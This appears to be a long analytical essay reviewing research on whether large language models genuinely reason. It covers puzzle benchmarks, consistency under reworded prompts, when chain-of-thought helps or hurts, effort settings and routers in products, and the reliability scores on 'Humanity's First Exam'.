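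Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests were at fault. Long lists of moves could exceed the output limit, and some models cut their lists short, noting that the pattern continues. Some instances of a third puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution because the boat held three people and six or more pairs had to cross. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics.

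Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable instances in a revised version. The result for River Crossing still held, because models mostly failed with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The output limit can't explain the main result for the Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen calculates that a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for at least 12 disks, and accepts that most models failed on much smaller puzzles. Lawsen attributes this to models stopping early because they misjudge how much they can write.

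That doesn't explain wrong moves near the start of a list. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. Occasional slips at a steady rate don't fit this pattern well. If one move in 40 were wrong, a model would make all 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle correctly less than half the time (0.975^31 is about 46%), but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always did. The models were evidently more likely to get each move wrong in larger puzzles, although the rule for making a move was the same.

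The programs show that the models could state the method, but they may have remembered it, since the puzzle is famous and its solution is widely published. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could carry out the method step by step, and they compare their ban on programs to a maths exam that requires integration by hand. The two sides were partly measuring different abilities, since a model could state the method without being able to carry it out, as many people can with long division.

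Later models have done things that are hard to reconcile with a general inability to reason. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), reasoning models soon reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open research problem in a single attempt. The model can't have remembered the solution, because nobody had found one. But solving one hard problem doesn't show that a model can apply a simple rule dependably, regardless of a problem's wording or length.

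### The same line of people, described twice

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, turn the argument about rules into a test. They borrow the distinction between competence and performance, and say that a claim of competence covers every problem that the same rule governs. To be competent, a model has to answer every equivalent presentation of every such problem correctly. If C_k is 1 when the model answers presentation k correctly and 0 when it doesn't, the condition for one problem with an original and K rewritten versions is:

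C_0 = C_1 = … = C_K = 1

No finite test can prove that a model meets this condition for a whole family of problems, but a single failure can show that it doesn't.

Their main task is to work out who stands in front of whom. A program puts n people in a line, writes a statement about the order of each pair of neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and shuffles these n − 1 statements. The question is whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. An equivalent version of the problem describes the same line with some statements reworded ("Bob is behind Amy") and all of them reshuffled, so the correct answer stays the same.

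Pairs of answers fall into three groups. R is the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions of a question right, D is the share in which it gets both wrong, and U is the share in which it gets exactly one right. The three shares add up to 1, and the average accuracy is R + U/2, because a pair in U contains one correct answer out of two.

With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the problems correctly in their original wording. But it got both versions right in only 56.8% of valid pairs, those in which both answers were a readable yes or no. It got both wrong in 10.5% and exactly one right in 32.7%. Its average accuracy on these pairs was therefore about 73% (56.8% plus half of 32.7%), even though nearly a third of its pairs of answers depended on the wording. If success on one version were independent of success on the other, GPT-4.1 would still get both right about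 53% of the time (0.775 × 0.685, its accuracy on the two versions). A correct answer to one version was therefore a very weak predictor of a correct answer to the other. Random guessing on these yes-or-no questions would give 50% accuracy and get both versions right a quarter of the time.

Chance explains only part of the inconsistency. Across all lengths from 4 to 1,024, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 96.4% of the time when it received an identical prompt twice, but only 87.9% when it received the two equivalent versions. Shuffling the statements had little effect on its accuracy, but turning all of them around reduced it by a further nine points.

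The choice of words mattered even more. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered yes to 78% of these questions, although yes was correct for only half of them. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, did better with "left" and "right" than with "in front of" and "behind". A person who understood both pairs would presumably find the tasks about equally easy.

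Jiang and Zhai also found a model that had learned the wrong rule. An early version of their program accidentally listed the names in the order of the line. After training on these problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored at least 99% at every length up to 2,048 people. Its accuracy on the original version fell to 62.3% once the names were shuffled. This supports the general suspicion behind the view, because a nearly perfect score over a wide range of lengths came almost entirely from a shortcut.

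### What happens when the model can reason first

GPT-4.1 had to answer yes or no immediately, and the other models in the main comparison also ran without a chain of thought. The models may therefore have an ability to reason that they had no chance to use in the test. Jiang and Zhai also tested GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. The table gives its accuracy on both versions.

| Reasoning effort | Original, 4 to 1,024 people | Equivalent, 4 to 1,024 people | Original, 2,048 people | Equivalent, 2,048 people |
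|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

For problems with up to 1,024 people, these results strongly favour the view that models can reason but often don't. Raising GPT-5.4's effort to high, with the same prompt and no hint, reduced the share of original problems it missed from nearly a quarter to about one in a thousand. It gave the same answer to both versions 99.4% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B showed a similar pattern when it could write up to 24,000 tokens. It often reached that limit before finishing, but when it did finish, at least 99.6% of its answers were correct on either version.

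At 2,048 people the critics have a better case. More effort raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the original version from 67.0% to 94.0%, but left it at about two thirds on the equivalent version. The model had tokens to spare, using about 17,000 on average out of an allowance of more than 65,000. Something about the equivalent version made it much harder for the model. If all its answers were readable, the published figures imply that it got the original right and the equivalent wrong in 31% of pairs, and the reverse in 2%.

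It isn't clear that length caused these failures, because the longest problems also used a different method of rewording. For lines of up to 1,024 people, the program turned around a block of statements about one end of the line. For 2,048 people, it decided at random whether to turn around each statement, which mixed the two forms throughout. When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning, such mixing reduced its accuracy on the equivalent versions of the shorter problems from 82.6% to 74.9%. Jiang and Zhai don't report the effect at high effort, and they caution against attributing the failures at 2,048 people to length alone.

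The question also allows a shortcut. The people at the two ends of the line each appear in only one statement, because each has only one neighbour. If the question is about Heather and Michelle, and the only statement about Heather puts her in front of Charles, she must be first in the line. A model that notices this can ignore all the other statements, so it can answer correctly without following a chain of a thousand comparisons. A model might also answer wrongly only because it failed to find the right statement in a very long text. Jiang and Zhai say their results can't distinguish failures of inference from failures to retrieve a statement or handle its wording. They also warn against concluding that a model that fails their test has no useful reasoning ability.

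### How much generality is it fair to demand?

No person could meet Jiang and Zhai's condition if it is taken literally. Someone who worked through all 1,023 statements about a line of 1,024 people with pencil and paper, handling each with 99.9% accuracy, would have a 36% chance of making no mistakes (0.999^1023). Nobody would conclude from a mistake that this person doesn't understand "in front of". People fail to meet the condition even on short problems, as the scenarios about soup and stoves showed.

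We say people can do long multiplication even though they make mistakes, because they can multiply larger numbers if they have more time, more paper and a chance to check their work. It seems fair to apply the same test to a model, whose chain of thought serves as its paper. More reasoning should let it solve larger problems, at least until it runs out of room. When it has enough room, rewording a problem without changing the rule for solving it should lower its accuracy only slightly.

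By this standard, GPT-4.1's failures at 1,024 people are weak evidence of a missing ability, because it had no equivalent of scratch paper. The reasoning models that failed the Apple puzzles had plenty, and for two of the puzzles they also had written instructions. A patient person with those instructions could make the 255 moves for eight disks, so these models did lack something we could fairly expect of them. With high effort, GPT-5.4 meets the standard on lines of up to 1,024 people, at least for the kind of rewording used in that test.

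GPT-5.4's result on the equivalent version at 2,048 people is the best current evidence for a missing ability, because extra reasoning didn't help and the model left most of its allowance unused. The obvious next experiment is to mix the two forms of statement throughout the shorter problems and run GPT-5.4 on them at high effort. If it still scored close to 99%, the failure at 2,048 people would have to involve length, and people might well fail in a similar way. If it failed on the mixed problems too, its high scores on the original shorter problems would have depended on an easy arrangement of the wording, and the critics would be right that it had learned something narrower than the rule.

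## The view that the fault lies in choosing when to reason

High effort removed nearly all of GPT-5.4's mistakes about lines of up to 1,024 people, but a long chain of thought costs money, keeps the user waiting, and makes the answers to some questions worse. A sensible system would therefore work some questions out and answer others straight away. On this view, models and the software that runs them choose badly between the two, sometimes answering at once when they should have worked something out and sometimes writing thousands of tokens about a question that needed one sentence.

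People who hold this view can agree that models often don't use the reasoning abilities they have, but they dispute that more reasoning is always the remedy. More reasoning would at worst be a waste if models only ever reasoned too little, but if they also reason too much, a general push towards more reasoning will fix some answers and spoil others.

### Where a chain of thought helps

How much a chain of thought helps depends heavily on the question. For *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2025, first released in 2024), Sprague, Yin and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought ("CoT") with a direct answer. In those papers, a chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words by a fixed procedure, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score rose only from 56.1 to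 56.8.

They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Chain of thought raised scores on GSM8K by as much as 66.9 points, but it helped little or not at all on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from items where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. The chain of thought mainly helped models carry out calculations, and models did better still when they wrote the equations and had an external program solve them.

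Sprague and colleagues conclude that a system could save money by using a chain of thought selectively, but it's less clear how the system would choose when to use one. The equals sign sometimes appears only in the response, after the model has started working, and outside maths the researchers found no feature of a question that predicted whether a chain of thought would help. The car wash question contains no equation, so a system that went by these averages would answer it without a chain of thought.

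The models in this study reasoned because a prompt asked them to. Reasoning models may gain on a wider range of questions.

### When reasoning makes the answer worse

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning helps models follow instructions. One of their benchmarks, IFEval, has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum of 400 words or a ban on commas. Prompting for a chain of thought lowered the scores of 13 out of 14 models. The researchers read the responses and found that reasoning helped with formats and with odd requirements, such as using the letter q six times. But models also planned the content without keeping to the word limit, or added a helpful comment to a response that should have contained only a quotation.

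The researchers tried two ways of reasoning selectively. In one, the model decided from the instruction whether it needed a chain of thought. In the other, a separate classifier decided. It had been trained on half of the questions to predict when reasoning would help that model. The table shows some of the IFEval scores.

| | Never reasons | Always reasons | Model decides | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
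| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 59.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.6% | 76.9% | 77.3% | 82.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

Models that decided for themselves when to reason did so in most of the cases where it helped, but also in many where it didn't. Letting the classifiers decide recovered much of the loss. On this benchmark, though, the classifier still did worse than never reasoning for 11 of the 14 models. This comparison is rough because the classifiers' scores come from only half of the questions. Qwen2.5 7B was the only model for which choosing when to reason clearly beat both always reasoning and never reasoning.

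Two reasoning models' scores fell only slightly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2% with its thinking mode on and 90.6% with it off, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% against 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without training in reasoning. But training in reasoning doesn't always prevent a larger loss. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from 30.9% to 25.1% when prompted for a chain of thought, about as large a drop as Qwen2.5 7B's.

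Longer reasoning can lead a model to get a trivial question wrong. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had, for example, an apple and an orange, added up to five irrelevant statements about topics such as probability, and asked how many fruits they had. The answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. The chains of thought often included the simple answer but then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

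Other questions borrowed the wording of famous puzzles. One gave the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and asked how many rooms there were. Models tried to apply the solution to the Birthday Paradox. In this case, adding irrelevant statements tended to improve accuracy, most of all for OpenAI's o3, apparently because they made the question look less like the famous puzzle.

Gema and colleagues compared shorter and longer reasoning in two ways. In one, they asked the model to reason more or less. In the other, they let it reason freely and compared the shorter and longer of five responses to each question. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the fruit questions fell from 70% to 30% with five irrelevant statements, but only when it reasoned freely. A model may write more when it is already confused, so the extra length could be a symptom of the mistake rather than its cause. The result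 for Claude Opus 4 is more convincing because it appeared under both methods.

The harm was also limited to certain tasks, models and prompts. Accuracy on ordinary arithmetic problems stayed high at every reasoning length, and o3 was mostly stable on the fruit questions. When predicting students' grades from their habits, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress as it reasoned for longer. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

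*DNR Bench* (short for "Don't Reason"; Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2025) contains 150 prompts designed to make models reason when a short response would be best. One recipe uses 60% of 200 mL of milk in the batter and splits the rest equally between frosting and glaze, but also lists 70 mL for the frosting. This is impossible, since an equal split leaves 40 mL for each, and the right response is to say so. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning identified the contradiction early and then wrote more than 29,000 tokens trying to resolve it. When instructed in the prompt to point out unsolvable problems, it answered correctly within 2,760 tokens.

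On the prompts in *DNR Bench*, reasoning models wrote up to 70 times as many tokens as GPT-4o, which had no special training in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored zero on 50 unanswerable questions and GPT-4o scored 42%, but these scores count only answers that a model completed within 1,000 tokens. Without this limit, and with the instruction to point out unsolvable problems, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better than GPT-4o on average. *DNR Bench* is therefore better evidence that these models reason more than they need to than that reasoning makes their answers worse.

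Some prompts describe a difficult scientific problem but end with a casual question, such as how the model is doing, and the model should answer only that question. Adding the instruction to these prompts lowered GPT-4o's score from 84% to 8%.

Training can change whether extra reasoning helps or hurts. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound, whose accuracy fell sharply when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning steps, its accuracy rose as its reasoning got longer, up to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with a chain of thought of only about 35 to 40 tokens.

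All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the models differed a lot. The harm therefore seems to depend on how a model was trained, and we can't infer from these results how large it is in the leading models of 2026.

### Choosing a kind of reasoning

A model that reasons also has to pick a suitable kind of reasoning. Deduction works out what must follow from given statements, induction infers a general rule from examples, and abduction looks for the most likely explanation of an observation. In *Compliance versus Sensibility*, Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) gave eight models questions that each suited one of these kinds and told the models which kind to use, often one that didn't fit the question.

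Another model then judged which kind of reasoning each response used. In 43.5% of cases, the models ignored the instruction and reasoned in the way that suited the question. In 18.6%, they followed an unsuitable instruction. In most of the rest, the instruction suited the question. When told to use abduction to decide whether Missoula is in Montana, for example, Llama 3.3 70B wrote about the "most probable and simplest hypothesis" but took the answer directly from one of the premises.

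The models were usually more accurate when they used a kind of reasoning that suited the question, by 20 to 40 points on a dataset of formal logic. GPT-5.1 used a suitable kind 88.1% of the time, compared with 58.2% for Llama 3.1 8B.

These results count somewhat against the view that models choose badly, since most of them picked a suitable kind of reasoning even when the user asked for another. However, every prompt asked for detailed reasoning, so we can't infer that the models would have started reasoning on their own. The judge also saw only the written text, which may not always have been what produced the answer, since models often got the right answer with an unsuitable kind of reasoning.

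### How products make the choice

In some products, such as Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, the user sets an effort level and the software attaches it to each request. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users can change the level with a command, and anyone who doesn't gets the default. The same level then applies to easy and hard questions, although the model may still vary how much it writes. Someone who chose low effort for routine edits is likely to get too little reasoning on a question that only looks routine, with no warning.

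Other products use a router, separate software that chooses a model for each question. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower model that reasons more deeply, and a router that picks between them. The router chooses based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it requires and any explicit request such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trains the router on signals including when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) promised that users would no longer need to choose the right model for a task.

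If the router mistakes a tricky question for an easy one, the fast model answers it instead of the slower one. The user may not notice, because a fluent wrong answer gives them no reason to switch models. The router's training may then not reflect the mistake either, unless someone checks the answer. This could still happen well after GPT-5's launch. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026), ChatGPT's router was still sending some questions to a model without reasoning steps in February 2026.

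OpenAI also planned to combine the two models into one. A model that sets its own effort can answer immediately or begin a chain of thought, and after each step it can continue or stop. It can therefore correct an early misjudgment of a question's difficulty, which is impossible once a router has sent the question to a model that can't reason at length. But it has to write enough for the difficulty to become apparent. If it treats a tricky question as easy and answers in the first few tokens, the user is no better off than with a router that made the same mistake. A model can also fail to stop, as in the milk example.

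### Changes that left the models alone

Companies sometimes change how much reasoning users get without changing the model, which provides a natural experiment in tendency.

GPT-5's router failed on the day the model launched in August 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that the "autoswitcher" had been out of service for part of launch day, so "GPT-5 seemed way dumber" (post copied in Willison, 2025, and quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). He added that OpenAI was changing how the router chose between models so that users would get the right one more often. He gave no measurements and didn't say where questions went during the failure, though his explanation makes most sense if they went to the fast model.

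According to Anthropic, it lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium on 4 March 2026 because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default. The change did not affect programmers who used the same models directly, without Claude Code.

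Two other problems make the complaints harder to interpret. From 26 March, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made it forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep responses short, which one evaluation later showed had caused a 3% drop. So only complaints from before 26 March could be due to effort alone, and Anthropic published no figures for how much quality fell in that period. Still, the complaints began soon after the change in effort, and the company considered them serious enough to reverse it.

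### When reasoning pays

Suppose that reasoning about a question costs an extra 2 cents, including the value of the user's time, and that a wrong answer costs $1. (All the numbers in this example are made up.) Reasoning pays when:

gain in accuracy × cost of an error > extra cost of reasoning

Here, that means a gain of more than 2 percentage points. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time without reasoning and 90% of the time with it, spending 2 cents on reasoning saves 30 cents on average. If the model gets it right 99% of the time either way, the 2 cents are wasted.

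To apply this rule, a system has to use the question's appearance to estimate how much reasoning would help. Suppose that 20 out of every 1,000 questions that look easy are actually tricky. The model gets 10% of the tricky ones right if it answers at once and 90% if it reasons, and it gets 99% of the others right either way. Reasoning about all 1,000 would cost $20 and prevent 16 errors, worth $1 each. Under the rule, the model therefore answers at once and gets 18 of the 20 tricky questions wrong. Reasoning about those 20 alone would cost 40 cents and save $16, but the system can't tell which ones they are.

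Small changes in the numbers reverse the recommendation. If more than 25 of the 1,000 questions were tricky, or if an error cost more than $1.25, reasoning about every question would be cheaper. A company that underestimates either number will set the default too low, and an average score may not reveal the problem. In this example, answering at once reduces overall accuracy only from 98.8% to 97.2%, even though it gets nearly all the tricky questions wrong. Something similar might explain why a loss that looked slight in Anthropic's tests still bothered users, but Anthropic didn't publish the detailed results needed to check.

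Starting with a short check could be better. Suppose that a few lines of working cost 0.3 cents and reveal 15 of the 20 tricky questions, with no false alarms. Checking all 1,000 questions would cost $3. Full reasoning about the 15 would cost another 30 cents and prevent 12 errors, for a net saving of $8.70. This is a good argument for letting a model decide how much to reason as it goes along, but it holds only if a few lines are enough to reveal the difficulty. For some questions, noticing the difficulty may take most of the reasoning needed to answer them. If a model can't notice the difficulty even when it stops to check, it lacks an ability, and a better rule for when to reason won't help.

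## How often current models answer easy questions correctly every time

Most of the experiments above used models from 2025 or earlier, so their failure rates may be out of date. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released the most recent measurement, a set of easy questions with the scores of 18 models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests measure a model's ceiling, the hardest things it can do, and hide how low its floor is. They wanted to know how many elementary questions a model gets right every time, even when the questions change slightly.

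The pattern of a model's failures matters as much as their number. Random slips are weak evidence that it lacks the ability to reason. Repeated failures on the same questions would support the critics more strongly, although a model that can reason would also fail them repeatedly if it always treated them as too easy to need reasoning.

### How the exam works

Kelly and colleagues began with posts on X and Reddit in which people showed new models failing at simple tasks. The failures fell into five areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with a false premise. The researchers ran a trial with 500 prompts, many of which tested several skills at once. After the trial, they split the five areas into 23 narrower skills and wrote new questions for each.

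A question had to be easy to explain and solvable with common sense or eyesight, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. The researchers tested each question four times on five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. This produced 321 seed questions, and the final exam has 136, covering 20 of the skills. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, at least three out of four human raters answered each of the 136 correctly.

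Each seed question has three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Seeds and variants together make 544 prompts. In one, the model is shown some coffee mugs and has to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Every model answered every prompt six times, without web search or code. The main score, family pass^4, estimates the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four versions of a question (a family) four times. Family pass@4, as Faisal describes it, only requires the model to solve the family at least once.

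### The size of the gap

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single attempts, according to Faisal, and scored 92.4% on family pass^4. The top five models each scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts and 100% on family pass@4, but Kelly and colleagues report that they averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. On that measure, Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

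Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap, which ranges from 7.6 points for Astra to 80.1 points for the least consistent model. They present it as the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably, but family pass@4 is as lenient as any pass@k with many attempts. A model with only a 25% chance of success on each attempt would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 (1 − 0.75^16). The leading models' single-attempt scores are much better evidence that they have most of these abilities.

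Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than all of the top five models, even though the selection of questions favoured people. A question entered the exam only if a model failed it, and stayed only if most of the raters answered it correctly. We can't tell from single attempts how often a person would be right on 16 out of 16 attempts, and some of the raters' mistakes were probably slips they would not have repeated.

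Because of this selection, the exam also can't measure how often a model fails easy questions in ordinary use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing to discover faults from testing to assess reliability. A test that represents the intended use may find fewer unknown faults, but it gives stronger evidence of how dependable the model will be for its users. Humanity's First Exam is closer to a search for faults. Someone who asks a chatbot ordinary easy questions will probably see a lower failure rate than the exam's, but someone who needs it to read signs and count objects in photographs may see a similar one.

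The scores are also somewhat imprecise because they are based on only 136 families. By a rough calculation, Astra's 92.4% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so small differences between the leading models mean little. The gap has probably been shrinking, since Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* mentions significant progress by frontier models in the six months before the launch, but gives no figures.

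### The failures cluster

We can partly infer how Astra's mistakes are distributed from its two scores. It got 2.2% of single attempts wrong, and the table shows what its family pass^4 would be if those mistakes were distributed in different ways.

| Pattern of mistakes | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|
| A 2.2% risk on every attempt, whatever the prompt | 70% |
| 12 prompts that always fail, each in a different family | 91% |
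| 12 prompts that always fail, making up three whole families | 98% |
| Astra's actual score | 92.4% |

If the mistakes were spread randomly across families, the score would be much lower (0.978^16 is about 70%). The mistakes must therefore be concentrated in a few families, though Astra solved every family at least once.

If pass^k was estimated in the usual way, a model that gets five out of six responses right on one prompt, and everything else in the family right, receives a third of the credit for that family, because only 5 of the 15 possible groups of four responses contain no mistake. The model therefore loses between two thirds and all of the credit for any family in which it makes a mistake. Astra lost the equivalent of 10.3 families (7.6% of 136), so it must have made mistakes in between 11 and 15 families and none in the other 120 or more. It gave about 72 wrong responses out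 of 3,264, which is an average of about five to seven out of 24 in each family with a mistake.

The averages are consistent with two explanations for five to seven mistakes in 24 attempts. The model may have failed one version of the question every time and never failed the other three, in which case something about one image or wording causes the mistakes and trying again wouldn't help. Or it may have failed each version once or twice in six attempts because it is unreliable at that particular skill.

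Neither possibility matches the idea of a model that can do everything and occasionally slips. Astra is closer to model B, which always failed the same 5% of questions, than to model A, which had the same small risk of failure on every question. The weaker models may be different. One that scores 18.6% on family pass^4 has made mistakes in most families, and many of its failures could be due to chance.

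### Sight and reasoning

Much of the exam tests visual perception rather than reasoning. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 79 of the families use images and 57 use only text. Visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers. In 31% of wrong answers, the model misjudged a position, direction or path in the image, and in 23% it miscounted objects.

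Prompts with images make up 58% of the exam but produce at least 73% of the mistakes, so a prompt with an image is at least about twice as likely to lead to a mistake as one without. A model that counts five mugs without steam when there are four may still be reasoning well about what it has seen. On Millière and Rathkopf's account, misreading the picture would be an obstacle that hides the ability to reason.

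Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning at the time of answering helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. This may be because a chain of thought can only use what the model has already extracted from the image. On text and symbolic tasks, the same model did better when it reasoned more, which favours the view that models can reason but often don't. On visual tasks, the result suggests that the model lacks some ability, though that ability may be perception rather than reasoning.

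The exam tests little of the everyday reasoning that most of the argument is about. Only four families test common sense about the physical world, and only two test cause and effect or hypothetical situations. Another 13 test whether a model follows strict instructions that go against its natural way of answering, and eight test whether it can manipulate symbols by rule while ignoring what they mean. A question like the one about the car wash would belong to one of the two smallest groups, where failing a single family changes that group's score by 25 or 50 points.

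### Chance and wording compared

A cleaner way to separate random from systematic mistakes is to repeat one wording of a question several times, then try other wordings with the same meaning, and see which changes the results more. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B this way in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. They used 402 questions from the public tests SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school maths problems). Each model answered seven wordings of every question, five times per wording.

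In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, two answers to a question were more likely to differ in correctness when the question was reworded than when the wording stayed the same. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for variation. On TruthfulQA, pairs of answers from Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% when it changed.

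These two figures let us divide the variation between chance and wording. If a model has probability p of answering one wording correctly, two attempts at it disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance due to chance. Two attempts at different wordings are also affected by differences in p between wordings, so they disagree with probability about twice the total variance. For Qwen3 8B, chance therefore accounts for about 38% of the variation in its answers to a question (6.6 ÷ 17.2), and wording for the other 62%. Jiang and Zhai's comparison of identical and equivalent prompts found a difference in the same direction for GPT-4.1.

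Faghih and colleagues compared five attempts at one wording of a prompt with one attempt at each of five wordings. Varying the wording raised the chance of at least one success (pass@5) by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five successes (pass^5) by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Pass@k measured with a single wording therefore underestimates what these models could do, and pass^k measured that way overestimates how dependable they are for people who phrase things in their own way.

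In the main part of their study, Faghih and colleagues ran more than 20 models on six tests and counted a question as brittle if a model got some wordings right and others wrong. For the median model, 55% of TruthfulQA questions were brittle, as were 37% of questions in MMLU, a multi-subject exam, and between 20% and 24% of GSM8K problems. Unlike Mirzadeh and colleagues, who changed the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, Faghih and colleagues kept the numbers the same, so rephrasing alone changed whether a model answered correctly.

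Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are close to a real-life version of models A and B. They had almost the same average score on MMLU across all wordings, but Llama 3 was 10.0 points more likely to get all five wordings of a question right, and Llama 3.1 was 9.3 points more likely to get at least one right. With two attempts, this trade-off is exact. If a is the share of a question's wordings that a model gets right, the chance of at least one success in two is 1 − (1 − a)² and the chance of two successes is a², and these add up to 2a. So if two models have the same average, the one more likely to succeed at least once is less likely to succeed twice, by the same amount.

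Most of these models are small or old, and the questions aren't all easy. A language model also wrote the alternative wordings, but an automatic check tested whether they kept the original meaning, and human checkers agreed with its results in 97% to 98% of cases. The effect could well be larger or smaller for the leading models of late 2026. But Astra's mistakes are concentrated in a few families, which suggests that they too depend more on the question than on luck.

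### Whether reasoning makes answers more consistent

If models are inconsistent because they don't reason, writing a long chain of thought should make them more consistent. Faghih and colleagues tested this with six sizes of Qwen3. On GSM8K, turning on the long chain of thought made answers to 20% of the problems more dependable across wordings and answers to 7% less dependable. For all six sizes, the share of problems solved under every wording rose more than accuracy did.

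On MMLU, by contrast, the long chain of thought lowered average accuracy by only 3.0 points but lowered the share of questions that the models answered correctly under every wording by 10.9 points. Qwen3-32B lost 7.1 points of accuracy and 23.2 points of this dependable share. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the original wording rose by 6.2 points while its dependable share fell by 4.4, so a test using only the original wording would have suggested that reasoning had improved the model.

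Perhaps different routes through a maths problem lead to the same number if every step is correct, while a chain of thought about a general knowledge question has no similar constraint, so small differences in wording could lead to different answers. Whatever the cause, the result counts against the simple version of the view that models can reason but often don't, and supports the view that they need to choose when to reason. Sprague and colleagues found that a chain of thought hardly helps on average outside maths and logic, and here the small change in the average hid a much larger loss of consistency.

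### What voting can repair

One way to reduce inconsistency is to have a model answer the same question several times and take the most common answer. This works well on random mistakes. With five attempts, Model A gets the wrong final answer only if at least three are wrong, which happens about 0.1% of the time. Its chance of answering 16 questions in a row correctly rises from 44% to 98%. Model B repeats its wrong answers all five times, so it stays at 95%.

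| | One attempt | Vote of five | 16 correct in a row, one attempt each | 16 correct in a row, vote of five each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 99.9% | 44% | 98% |

Voting can also lower accuracy, because it discards the less common answer even when that answer is correct. If a model has a 30% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, the majority of five answers will be right only 16% of the time.

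*Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes a test by Mesut Cicek and colleagues at Washington State University and elsewhere. They took 719 hypotheses from business research papers and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether the research supported each one. In 2025, with GPT-5 mini, 80% of the answers were correct, and the model got 72.9% of the hypotheses right all ten times. If each answer had independently had an 80% chance of being correct, the model would have gotten only about 11% of the hypotheses right all ten times, so most of the mistakes were systematic rather than random.

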